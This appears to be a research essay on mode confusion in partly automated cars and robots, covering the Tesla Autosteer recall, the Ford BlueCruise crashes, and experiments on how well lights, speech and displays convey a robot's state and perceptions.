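Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, nearly all those it had built for the US market with Autosteer. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that may not be enough to prevent "driver misuse". It lists mode confusion, in which drivers "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged", separately from drivers being unprepared to intervene. It also lists drivers who don't recognise that they are using Autosteer where it may work poorly.

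The remedy was a software update. In its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla promised more prominent visual alerts on the screen and a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off. The update also added checks when the driver switches Autosteer on, uses it away from motorways or approaches traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually be suspended from using Autosteer. The new alerts and simpler switching could reduce mode confusion, while the suspensions mainly target inattention. The exact changes depended on the car's hardware, and cars without a cabin camera got the update later.

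On the day NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and cites concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and the agency wanted to know why they were not part of the recall. The new investigation explicitly covers mode confusion.

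NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, almost 99 per cent, had received the software remedy by January 2026. It does not establish that the remedy worked, and the agency does not appear to have announced a result of the follow-up investigation.

### Who is responsible, and who is likely to be mistaken

Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and wrote that it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. In the recall report, Tesla states that the driver operates the car and must keep both hands on the wheel, watch the road and intervene when necessary. Ford tells owners much the same. NHTSA does not dispute this. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told a conference in January 2026 that today's systems only assist and that "you're driving".

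NHTSA answered Tesla that the misuse was foreseeable, so the design had to guard against it. In its view, Autopilot invited confidence because it was easy to switch on and took firm control of the steering, while its checks on the driver were weak. Drivers had crashed even though they satisfied Tesla's own checks on their attention, which was strong evidence for the agency's view. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (AAA Foundation, 2020) found that subtle differences in how consumer information describes a partly automated driving system can strongly affect what people expect of it.

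The two sides are partly answering different questions. A rule about responsibility settles who should have been watching, but it does not help a driver notice that the automated steering has switched off. Even a driver who fully accepts that responsibility can be wrong about which mode the car is in.

### BlueCruise: knowing the mode was not enough

Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-free mode for certain mapped motorways and a mode that requires hands on the wheel, each with its own icon on the instrument panel. The car switches from hands-free to hands-required by itself if, for example, the driver accelerates past 80 mph. The two fatal crashes described in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) probably had causes other than mode confusion, though this design seems likely to cause it.

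In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in BlueCruise's hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away. Earlier in the trip, the car had twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and prompted the driver to hold the wheel, which he did within two seconds each time. He later told police, correctly, that BlueCruise had been on. His responses to the prompts and his statement to police are good evidence that he was keeping track of the mode.

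The driver was following directions to a charging station, and in the last five seconds before the crash he looked mostly at the central screen. The car had warned him about looking away 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. It gave no warning in the final five seconds because his last glance at the road, though only 0.2 seconds long, restarted its five-second timer, and the system classed him as attentive. The NTSB concluded that he understood the system and its limits but relied on it too much.

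He may have understood it less well than that. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for vehicles that its sensors have never seen moving, because false alarms could make it brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual does not mention this. Emergency braking is a separate function with no such cut-off, but Ford did not expect it to react reliably to a stationary car at that speed at night. A driver who had read the whole manual and checked the icon could still have expected the car to slow down, because he misunderstood its policy rather than its state.

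Eight days after the San Antonio crash, a second Mach-E in hands-free mode killed two people beside their stopped cars in Philadelphia. Its recorder saved some of the software's detections. Two seconds before impact, the system was tracking a moving car, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped ones. It registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, when the Mach-E was less than 50 feet away. Until then, anyone who assumed that the system had detected the obstacle would have been wrong.

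We don't know whether the driver assumed this, and there are simpler explanations. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit. She was driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and was probably using her phone. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, reports that Ford responded by pointing out that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Cockpit designers used to give pilots a similar answer, that the system had performed as designed. The NTSB criticised the design itself, including a driver monitor that could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

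A newer investigation concerns cars that may not detect when their cameras' view is poor. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that drivers must still supervise, under the title *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode* reports nine incidents, with one death. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) had reviewed, the software did not detect that the cameras' view had deteriorated, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. In additional crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. When the car gives no warning, the driver has to notice the problem some other way, and displays of what the car has detected might help.

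### Watching drivers on the road

Researchers riding in the car can watch drivers and ask what they believe, which crash investigators have to infer. In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020), 21 people drove a partly automated car in normal highway traffic while researchers observed them. Some were mistaken about which level of automation was on. In another highway test, 16 people drove a car that offered manual driving, Level 2 and a simulated Level 3, in which the driver can stop watching the road until the car asks for help. Drivers switched Level 2 off by accident and became confused about the mode after leaving Level 3.

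These studies show that people make such mistakes in real traffic as well as in simulators. They can't show how often, because the samples were small and the cars were new to the drivers. Drivers could also have been more careful than usual because an observer was present.

Drivers have more chances to confuse modes when a car has more of them. Novakazi et al. (2025) report that studies have repeatedly found drivers unsure of the active mode in cars with several levels of automation, including drivers who think a level is off when it is on. Mohammad et al. add that drivers may overlook a mode because they do not know which functions their car has. In that case, a gap in their knowledge of the policy keeps them from considering that mode when they judge the car's state.

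Ford found both kinds of mistake during development, according to company documents reviewed by The Wall Street Journal. In 2018, it had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system. Eighty per cent of the drivers missed the first signal to take back the steering, a flashing green light, and presumably thought the car was still in charge until they noticed later warnings. One in four also wrongly believed that Super Cruise would bring the car back if it veered out of its lane. In Ford's 2019 test of its own system, 60 per cent believed this, and more than half failed to press the correct cruise control button.

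Ford says it improved its graphics and messages before the launch, and that nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the critical functions after one drive. If so, practice corrects many of the policy errors. It is less clear that practice would help people notice a green light. GM says the 2018 results do not reflect its current system or how familiar its customers now are with the technology.

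### What owners think their cars do

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed 1,260 owners of partly automated Teslas, GMs, Fords and Nissans. Most owners of each make thought that lane centring stayed on while they steered within the lane. At the time, this was true of the Ford and Nissan systems but not of the Tesla and GM ones. Many owners whose systems required hands on the wheel also thought they could drive hands-free for extended periods.

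This fits the 111 Autopilot crashes well. A Tesla owner who believes the car shares the steering can switch Autosteer off by nudging the wheel and have no reason to check whether it is still on. Degani and Heymann would call this a blocking state. Owners' beliefs may also affect what they do in difficult situations. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers accustomed to systems that switch off when they steer were less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel.

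A survey can only measure what people believe about the policy. The owners were not driving when they answered, so there was no current mode for them to mistake. The 1,260 answers show that many drivers hold beliefs that could lead to mode confusion, but not how many have experienced it.

### When the driver and the log disagree

After a crash, a driver's account may be the only evidence of what he believed, and he has reasons to blame the car. In May 2025, a Ford F-150 pickup sped up on an exit ramp near Toledo, Ohio, hit a guardrail and rolled over. The driver's wife, a Ford engineer riding in the passenger seat, told the company that BlueCruise had been on and would not turn off. Ford replied that neither BlueCruise nor the cruise control had been active in the 20 seconds before the crash, and that the driver had pressed the accelerator to the floor.

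A Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it by pushing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

If both logs are right, these drivers may have been wrong about the mode. Alternatively, they may have known the mode but confused the pedals, or settled on an explanation afterwards. Investigators can use a log to correct a driver's account of what the car was doing, but not to establish what he thought it was doing at the time.

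### Crashes without miles

As with the ship and factory accidents, nobody has counted how often people lose track of the mode without coming to harm. The 111 Autopilot crashes happened over less than six years, or about 20 a year. If the drivers of 2 million Teslas each switched off Autopilot's steering by hand once a week, they would do so about 100 million times a year, and about one override in 5 million would end in one of these crashes. If they did it once a year, the figure would be one in 100,000. Both frequencies are invented, and we cannot tell from the crash data which is closer to the truth.

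Even the crash counts are incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received data on a crash only if an airbag or similar device went off, and airbags deploy in 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

Comparisons of crash reports between makers are unreliable. Tesla accounted for 2,439 reports to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85 per cent of reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems, while nine other makers each reported fewer than ten. The NTSB thought differences between the systems alone were unlikely to explain so large a gap, since Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically and most other makers rely on other sources. It is also impossible to tell from the 20 crashes after the recall whether the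 remedy reduced the risk without knowing how many miles updated cars drove on Autopilot.

One way around the missing mileage is to compare whole cars. The NTSB cites an IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models, which found that cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. This is a reason to doubt that partial automation makes driving safer. It doesn't show whether drivers often misread the systems, because the harm from such mistakes could be small or cancel out a real benefit.

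The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require cars to record when partial automation is available and engaged, when it refuses to engage, and what alerts it gives. These records would make it much easier to establish which mode a car was in. To count cases of mode confusion, researchers would also have to ask drivers which mode they thought the car was in, on ordinary trips as well as after crashes.

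## Experiments on signals that show a robot's mode and next action

People can miss a state signal, as most drivers missed the flashing green light in Ford's test. They can also notice it but misunderstand it, or understand it and still not learn the state that matters. A designer therefore has to choose which states people need to tell apart, signal each one with a light, sound, text or movement, and test whether people new to the robot read the signals correctly.

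### Turning a robot's state into a light

Baraka and Veloso (2020), in *Mobile Service Robot State Revealing through Expressive Lights*, worked through these steps for CoBot, a wheeled robot that carries objects and escorts visitors around a university building. CoBot already had a screen and a voice, but people down the corridor could not read the screen, and spoken messages lasted only a moment. Lights stay on and are visible from a distance.

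The robot's software tracks variables such as its task, its location and its battery level. Baraka and Veloso combined these into ten conditions that matter to people nearby. "Blocked by an obstacle", for example, is true when something is in the robot's path and its current task is to drive somewhere. Several conditions can be true at once, so Baraka and Veloso ranked them. If something blocks the robot while it is escorting a visitor, the lights show the blockage. Some conditions come with a number, such as how much of the route is complete, which the lights can show as a progress bar.

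People unfamiliar with the robot would struggle to understand ten different light patterns, so Baraka and Veloso grouped most of the robot's conditions into three classes: making progress towards a goal, waiting for a person's help, and interrupted. A robot counts as interrupted whether an obstacle, a fault or a user has stopped it. They reasoned that the lights did not need to show the cause, which a screen or voice could explain.

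That grouping is reasonable for a robot that delivers coffee. On the driverless forklift in Washington State, it would have hidden whether the machine would restart by itself once the obstacle was gone or stay stopped. For a dangerous machine, it makes more sense to group states by what the machine will do next and what will trigger that action.

To choose the patterns, Baraka and Veloso surveyed 38 people with backgrounds in robotics, engineering or design. The most popular choices were a red light that came on quickly and faded slowly for "blocked", and a slow, soft blue light for "waiting". For the progress bar, the most popular colours were red and green. But when the robot used them in the building, they confused people who associated red with "blocked", so Baraka and Veloso changed the bar to green on dark blue. The survey hadn't revealed this problem because participants considered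 each situation separately.

### Whether strangers understood the lights

Baraka and Veloso then showed 42 people nine videos of the robot. Half of the people saw it with its lights on, and half with its lights off. After each video, viewers chose one of four explanations of the robot's behaviour. In one video, for instance, the robot stayed where it was after someone had taken the coffee from its basket, because it was waiting for the person to confirm that the task was finished. Viewers chose correctly 76 per cent of the time with the lights and 56 per cent without. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so people worked out a good deal from the situation alone, and the lights prevented a little under half of the mistakes that viewers made without them.

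A further test measured what people did. CoBot cannot press lift buttons, so it stood by a lift with a message on its screen asking passers-by to press one. With the blue "waiting" light on, 17 of 30 people helped, compared with 7 of 30 when the lights were off. This is better evidence than survey answers, but it doesn't establish that people understood the light, because they may only have noticed the robot and then read its screen. Baraka and Veloso think both attention and understanding played a part. A third group that saw an equally noticeable light with a different meaning would have helped to separate the two.

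### Lights, words and body movement compared

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of signal on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. Each of the 210 people recruited online watched ten clips from a set of 78. The clips lasted about ten seconds each and showed the robot at a pedestrian crossing, turning, passing someone or starting to move. Viewers then predicted its next action from six options: turn left, turn right, go straight ahead, let the pedestrian go first, stop, or something else. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were and how far they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

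The text and voice signals used the same short phrases, such as "TURNING LEFT". Lights on a display indicated a direction or showed that the robot was giving way. The robot signalled with its body by leaning or reaching towards the side it would turn to, or by crouching or bowing to give way. Some clips combined matching signals, and others combined contradictory ones, such as text for a right turn while the body turned left.

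| Signal | Correct predictions | Confidence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 14% | About 4.7 | About 4.5, the lowest |
| Body movement | About 44% | About 4.2 | No improvement |
| Lights | About 58% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Voice | About 82% | Above 5.5 | Above 5 |
| Text | About 88% | Above 5.5 | Above 5 |
| Signals that agree | No gain over text, voice or lights alone | Up to about 6.1 | Similar to text and voice |
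| Signals that conflict | Better than no signal | Lower, but not below no signal | Slightly lower |

None of the differences in trust were statistically significant. The differences in accuracy were large, but they depend on how the clips were made. Within each scenario the robot followed the same path whatever the signal, so viewers without a signal had little to go on. Their 14 per cent accuracy is slightly below the 17 per cent expected from guessing among six options. People who watch an ordinary robot slow down or start to turn would probably do better. The 88 per cent for text is also inflated, because the display was enlarged in the videos and one of the possible answers nearly repeated its words. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that video may overstate how well such signals work.

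More worryingly, viewers without a signal rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7, although they were almost always wrong. When the robot signalled with body movement, their accuracy tripled and their confidence fell. Before they saw any signal, they evidently did not realise how little they knew. A pedestrian who is equally unaware has no reason to wait for more information before stepping out.

Conflicting signals damaged confidence and trust less than Cohen and colleagues had expected. That may reassure a designer, but it is less good for the person in front of the robot. If the text announces a right turn and the body turns left, at least one signal is wrong, and it is sensible to doubt them. Cohen and colleagues do not explain which of two conflicting signals they counted as correct, so the accuracy figure for these clips is hard to interpret.

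### The same signals on video and in a museum

*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same signals online and in person. The robot was a wheeled base with a strip of lights. In half of the trials it also carried a NAO, a small humanoid robot that could speak, point and turn its head. The team designed a light signal and a NAO signal for each of five messages: that the robot was idle, was seeking attention, was about to turn, had an error or had met an obstacle. The analysis covered 97 people who watched videos and 139 visitors who watched the robot at the Deutsches Museum in Munich.

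The online results did not hold up in person. The average share of correct interpretations fell from 65 per cent online to 35 per cent in the museum. The lights suffered most, though people understood the green light for "idle" about equally well in both places. Across the two settings combined, the NAO did better on the three messages that the team had singled out in advance:

| Message | NAO | Lights | Light signal |
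|---|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | 85% | 39% | White, pulsing |
| Error | 91% | 77% | Red, pulsing |
| About to turn | 77% | 33% | Yellow, sweeping sideways |

Factors other than standing near a real robot may explain part of the drop. Online viewers could replay a clip, while museum visitors watched live in groups of 5 to 30, some from awkward angles. The visitors were also different people from the online viewers. However, the team had screened off the museum area and used a sound to mark when each message began and ended. A busy corridor would have neither, so people there might do even worse.

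Schreiter and colleagues recommend lights for simple states such as errors, and speech with gestures for movements such as turning. They call the lights equally effective for errors, but their figures of 77 and 91 per cent don't quite support this. The lights also pulsed red for both an error and a blocked path, so a passer-by who understood that red meant something was wrong still wouldn't know whether to call a technician or clear the path.

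The NAO explained aloud that the way was blocked and asked for help, but only 54 per cent of people classed this message as an error. That figure probably understates how well they understood it, because the list of answers had no "path blocked" option. Someone who understood every word might have chosen "tried to get attention" instead.

### Signals that nobody has explained

Multiple-choice questions can also make a signal look clearer than it is, because the right answer is usually among the options. Chi, Rébola and Malle (2026), in *What Does a Meow Mean?*, first asked people to interpret signals in their own words. The signals came from a robot cat they were developing for older adults who live alone. It meows and purrs, flashes coloured lights on its collar and shows icons on a small display. In an online experiment, 315 people over 65 saw the cat send nine messages, such as a reminder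 to take medicine or a request for charging, without being told what the signals meant.

One group received the full signals, another received them without sound and a third received them without icons. For the typical message, 62 per cent of people understood the full signal, 70 per cent understood it without sound and 41 per cent understood it without icons. These figures include defensible interpretations that did not exactly match what the designers intended. Results for the full signals ranged from 92 per cent, for the cat's response to a question about the doorbell, to 7 per cent, for its greeting when someone picked it up. Most people took that greeting for enjoyment, and Chi and colleagues came to agree with them.

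The request for charging is the message closest to a state signal. With the full signal, 79 per cent understood it, but only 49 per cent did without the icon of a battery and plug. For the medicine reminder, adding meows to the icon and lights reduced understanding from 85 to 62 per cent. Extra channels had not improved accuracy with the four-legged robot either. Sound worked much better when the cat was responding to something the person had done. Without any icon, 88 per cent understood the cat's purr when someone was petting it.

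People already associate some colours with particular meanings. Before the experiment, Chi and colleagues showed a focus group of four at a care home a flashing blue light meant as a medicine reminder. All four immediately thought of a medical emergency, and the designers later changed the light to red. In the experiment, practice helped participants judge the messages' likely meanings better the second time through, although nobody had told them the right answers. Participants without icons improved least.

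### Indicators on factory robots

A factory can teach its workers what each light means, and a standard could let them learn it once for all robots. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, has sections on status indication and on modes, and lists mode requirements among its main changes. According to ANSI, the US standards body, the mode selector switch should be lockable in each position, and each position should be clearly identifiable and allow only one mode.

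This helps the person at the controls tell automatic from manual mode, but a worker at the fence can't use it to find out why an arm in automatic mode is standing still.

Schreiter and colleagues argue that ISO 10218 gives little guidance on turning essential information into signals people can understand. Even one manufacturer may not use the same light for the same state. According to Doosan Robotics' manual page *Status and Flange LED Color for Each Mode*, when the motors have no power, the light is red on the company's M and H series and off on its A series. If the light on an A-series arm fails, the motors may seem to have no power when they do. A person could then think the arm is safe to approach, whereas in the earlier example a dark lamp meant that the pedestrian should wait.

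In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) go further, recommending that a display show the current mode, what the machine does in it and what will make that mode change. The forklift, for example, could have displayed a message that it would restart as soon as the obstacle was gone. They based their recommendations on published research and comments from practitioners, and write that the recommendations still need testing in practice.

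The ISO standard also leaves out many of the robots that strangers meet. It covers robots in industrial workplaces closed to the public, but not service robots, consumer products or any robot made before the new edition appeared in February 2025. It would not cover CoBot or the robot cat.

Whether the standard is binding depends on the country. OSHA's *Robotics*, a page on the US regulator's website, states that the agency has no specific standard for robotics and that industry standards of this kind are not OSHA regulations. General rules, such as those on controlling hazardous energy, still apply. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that US and Canadian versions of the new edition were in progress in 2025. In Europe, CEN's *Robotics* (2025) adopts the companion standard on robot installations, which members of CEN, a European standards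 body, must make a national standard.

### Turquoise lamps on cars

A United Nations task force is drafting a regulation on blue-green (turquoise) lamps for self-driving cars. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), draft specifications from June, would require them at the front and rear. They would light up automatically, only in fully automated mode, and the driver could not switch them by hand. A later draft, summarised by the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, sets rules only for vehicles that have the lamps and tentatively lets countries prohibit them.

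GlobalAutoRegs' entries for November 2026 show that the task force was still receiving comments, so no UN regulation on the lamps is in force yet. In June, the UN adopted a separate regulation on driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a September proposal that gives three reasons for the lamps: public acceptance, traffic management and enforcement, and the smooth passage of emergency vehicles. For these purposes, it is enough to know that the car is driving itself. A police officer who sees a driver looking at a phone, for instance, would want to know that. But the lamps don't show a pedestrian whether the car has detected her.

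The task force papers that GlobalAutoRegs lists for February to June 2026 include drafts, agendas and comments, but no test of how road users interpret the lamps. The proposed brightness, 50 to 300 candela at the front by day, affects whether people can see a lamp but not what they think it means. The museum robot's yellow turn signal imitated a car's indicator, which almost everyone knows, but only a third of people understood it. Most people have probably never seen a turquoise lamp on a car, so they would have to learn its meaning.

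### Interaction instead of decoding

All these signals rest on the idea that a robot has a hidden state, which a signal expresses and a person decodes. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, argues that this is a poor general model of social interaction. "Theory of mind" is the capacity to explain and predict behaviour by inferring hidden mental states. Jung thinks robotics has taken three assumptions from it: that meaning travels from inner states to behaviour, that people understand behaviour by inference, and that an onlooker has everything needed to understand behaviour.

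Jung draws instead on research into how people converse and coordinate with each other. On this view, behaviour has only a potential meaning until someone responds to it. A raised hand, for example, becomes a greeting when the other person responds to it as one. A robot's movement or light likewise has no clear meaning until people and the robot establish it together, so the robot should treat each action as a proposal, watch how people take it and correct any misunderstanding.

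In some of the experiments, people read the cat's greeting as enjoyment because they had just imagined picking it up, and sounds worked best when the cat was responding to them. Two people who meet in a corridor can get past each other by making small adjustments, without working out each other's plans, and a walking robot could perhaps do the same.

A motionless robot is a harder case because it gives a worker no behaviour to respond to, whether it is an arm waiting for a part or one in emergency stop. The arm is already in one of those states before she arrives, however she interprets what she sees. Jung also treats actions as probes that people and robots can use to find things out. But the most obvious way to probe a stopped arm is to reach in, which the worker needs to avoid until she knows its state.

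She could check more safely, for example by pressing a button that makes the arm's controller display its mode. That is a kind of interaction, but it helps her only because the display depends on the hidden state. She could also carry in the safety plug to keep the robot out of automatic mode, which leaves her less to infer. Jung's approach could improve the design of both exchanges, but she would still need to know whether the arm can move.

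Jung does not claim that it would. The argument is about social meaning, and whether a motor has power is not a social matter. Jung also accepts that theory of mind is valuable for robotics and has led to major advances. The criticism applies more directly to how researchers test signals, because someone watching a video can't step aside to see whether the robot slows down, and so is the kind of uninvolved onlooker Jung objects to.

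### From correct predictions to fewer injuries

None of these experiments measured injuries, and nobody in the video studies was in danger. Experimenters asked viewers to watch the robot and then asked what it would do. A worker may instead have her back to the robot, as the victims of the five fatal accidents that Sanderson and colleagues described apparently did, and she would then miss a signal light even if she knew what it meant.

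The accuracy percentages also don't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. A signal could raise accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent by correcting only harmless mistakes, in which case it would prevent no injuries.

Viewers also had little reason to doubt the signals, except in the clips where signals conflicted. Someone who believed every light or message would have scored well. Doing the same on a real street or factory floor would be overtrust if the signals were sometimes wrong, and these experiments could not detect it.

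Testing directly whether a light reduces injuries would take a very large experiment. Suppose a welding operator is injured once in every 100,000 approaches to a robot, and a light halves this rate (both figures are invented). Researchers would need to record about 4.7 million approaches with the light and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At the 30 approaches a day that Helander and Karwan reported, each group would need about 630 operators for a year.

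Preparation would be much easier to measure. Researchers could repeat Rahimi and Karwowski's experiment on stopped arms with and without a light, count how often people enter while the arm is still live, and include some trials in which the light is wrong.

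## Experiments on signals that show what a robot has perceived and how sure it is

A mode has a name and usually lasts for seconds or minutes, so one lamp can show it. What a robot has perceived is harder to show, because the robot's certainty comes in degrees and can change several times a second. In the earlier kerb example, if the camera software reports a person in two frames and misses her in the next two, the car's probability that she is there goes from 10 per cent to 67, 97, 79 and then 29 per cent, treating each frame as independent evidence. This takes 0.4 seconds at ten frames a second. A lamp tied to the car's 50 per cent threshold for yielding would come on and go out before a pedestrian could use it. Averaging the probability over a second or two would steady the lamp, but the lamp would then lag behind the car's current estimate.

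A robot can also hold a false belief without detecting the error. If mud covers a car's camera, the software detects nobody and calculates that the kerb is almost certainly empty, and a confidence display would show that result. A belief signal can therefore mislead even when it works perfectly, as the *Royal Majesty*'s console did. A mode lamp can break, but it rarely has this problem, because a controller is rarely wrong about its own mode. A belief signal can also help, by revealing the robot's error to someone who can see that the belief is false.

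### A live display of a robot's decisions

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether strangers understand a robot better when they can watch it choose what to do. Their small tracked robot searched a pen for people. Its program had six prioritized goals, called "drives", each of which took over when its conditions held. "Detect Human", for example, started when the robot had travelled far enough since last confirming a person, was near an obstacle and sensed heat. A screen showed the drives as a diagram and highlighted the active ones as the robot moved.

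In one experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, about half of them with the diagram. In another, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, with the diagram on a screen for 27 of them. Nobody explained the diagram. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who did not know who had seen the diagram scored the answers from 0 to 6. The diagram raised the average score from 1.86 to 3.39 on video and from 1.89 to 3.52 in person.

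Despite these large gains, the scores were still not much above half marks. Some people with technical degrees thought the robot was mapping the room in three dimensions or looking for certain colours. Participants also had trouble explaining why the robot sometimes stopped, a question that matters a great deal around industrial robots. It was sleeping to save its battery, and the diagram highlighted the sleep drive each time, but only one person who saw the video with the diagram gave this answer. This was partly because some viewers thought the question referred to the robot's brief stops to scan ahead. The researchers asked the visitors specifically about the stops when all the lights went out, and six people answered correctly.

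The scores mostly reflect what people had learned about the robot's policy. Seeing its drives change as it moved evidently helped them work out the rules, but nobody asked them at a given moment what the robot had just detected. The diagram would not have shown this reliably, because the heat sensor also responds to animals, so "Detect Human" could light up for a dog.

In person, people who saw the diagram were also more likely to say that they understood what the robot was trying to do (89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of the others). Such self-reports are a poor substitute for testing what people understand. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) developed a questionnaire on how transparent a robot seems and found that changing a robot's transparency affected people's trust and acceptance. But making the robot more predictable also changed how people rated its other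 qualities, so a designer can't infer from a high rating what people now know.

A screen doesn't help people who can't look at it. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its choices aloud instead, and found a comparable improvement in understanding.

### Showing drivers what the car has detected

A driver waiting for a partly automated car to brake needs to know whether it has detected the stopped lorry ahead. The car could report this in words, show detected vehicles on a screen, or indicate how confident it is.

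Koo and colleagues compared spoken messages in a 2015 driving experiment, which Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2018) summarise in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Messages about what the car was doing, such as braking, led to poor driving. Messages that gave the reason, such as an obstacle ahead, improved driving, and people preferred them. A driver can already feel the car brake, but she needs the message to know that the car has detected an obstacle, and she can then check the road for it.

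A car can signal only what it has detected, so if it misses a lorry, the driver has to notice that there was no signal. On a screen that draws every detected vehicle, the driver has to notice a missing symbol, which took some pilots in Sarter and Woods's study several minutes. In the Philadelphia crash, such a screen would have shown the stationary car only 0.4 seconds before impact.

The screen could still help a driver who sees the lorry in good time but assumes the car will deal with it. If the screen doesn't show the lorry, she has a reason to brake. The screen would do little for a driver looking at a phone, and it gives every driver one more thing to look at. At 75 mph, the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car travels about 34 metres during a one-second glance. A trial should therefore measure drivers' workload, where they look and how soon they take over.

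A confidence display shows the driver when the car becomes less sure, for example with a bar that falls when lane markings fade. It works only if the car's confidence falls along with its performance. In the Full Self-Driving crashes where the software did not detect that the cameras' view was poor, a confidence bar might well have stayed high. Higher trust is also a poor measure of a display's success, because a display that accurately shows drivers that a system is weak should lower their trust.

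### When the message to a pedestrian is wrong

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what pedestrians do when a car's signal is wrong. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 took part in a simulator at the University of Leeds, a room where they could walk freely in a projected street. In each of 50 trials, an automated car came round a corner at 30 mph, and the participant decided whether to cross. The researchers told participants beforehand that a pulsing white band of light on the car meant it was giving way, and that a car without the light might or might not stop.

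The light was correct in the first 36 trials. It came on 18 times, and the car stopped every time. In trial 37 it came on when the car was 38 metres (about 2.8 seconds) away from the participant, but the car kept going at 30 mph. Thirty-five per cent of participants were on the road when the car passed, and some had walked more than a metre into its path.

That figure leaves out seven people who had often walked in front of cars that showed no light. Excluding them makes sense because their behaviour would have revealed little about the effect of the light. The rest had nearly always waited for cars that did not give way, so the light almost certainly led them to step into the road.

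The researchers measured overtrust by recording where each person was standing when the car passed and by asking them after every trial to rate risk, understanding and trust from 1 to 10. Average trust fell to about 2 when the light was wrong and recovered almost at once in the next trials. The positions are better evidence of overtrust than the ratings, because they show that people relied on the light even though the car itself gave no sign of slowing.

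The light had always come on one second before the car began to brake for half of the participants, and one second after for the other half. The early-light group had some reason to ignore the car's speed, since they were used to seeing the light before the car slowed, whereas the late-light group could have checked it. The two groups were about equally likely to step out at the first wrong light. At the second, in trial 50, some of the late-light group stepped out, but nobody in the early-light group did. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early-light group had learned to use the extra second to check that the car was slowing.

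An earlier experiment seems to contradict this one. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, put 18 people in front of a virtual-reality car that displayed a green walking figure if it would stop and a yellow hand if it would not. Each person had twelve trials. For nine of the 18, the display was wrong in the ninth trial, and all nine waited.

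However, only about half of the nine saw the dangerous error, a false green figure. If 35 per cent of people would step out at a false green figure, the chance that none of four or five would do so is between 12 and 18 per cent, so the result is compatible with the one from Leeds. The others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped. They stayed on the pavement, which suggests that they gave the display more weight than the car's movement.

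Holländer and colleagues define overtrust as underestimating risk, either how likely a system is to fail or how bad a failure would be. They measured it using decision times, signs of hesitation and ratings from 1 to 5 after each trial. Trust fell in the ninth trial and returned to its previous level in the tenth, which they take as a possible sign of overtrust. That is plausible but not certain, because people asked after a normal trial may be rating only that trial. A stronger sign came at the end, when seven of the nine people who had seen the mistake said the car had behaved as expected.

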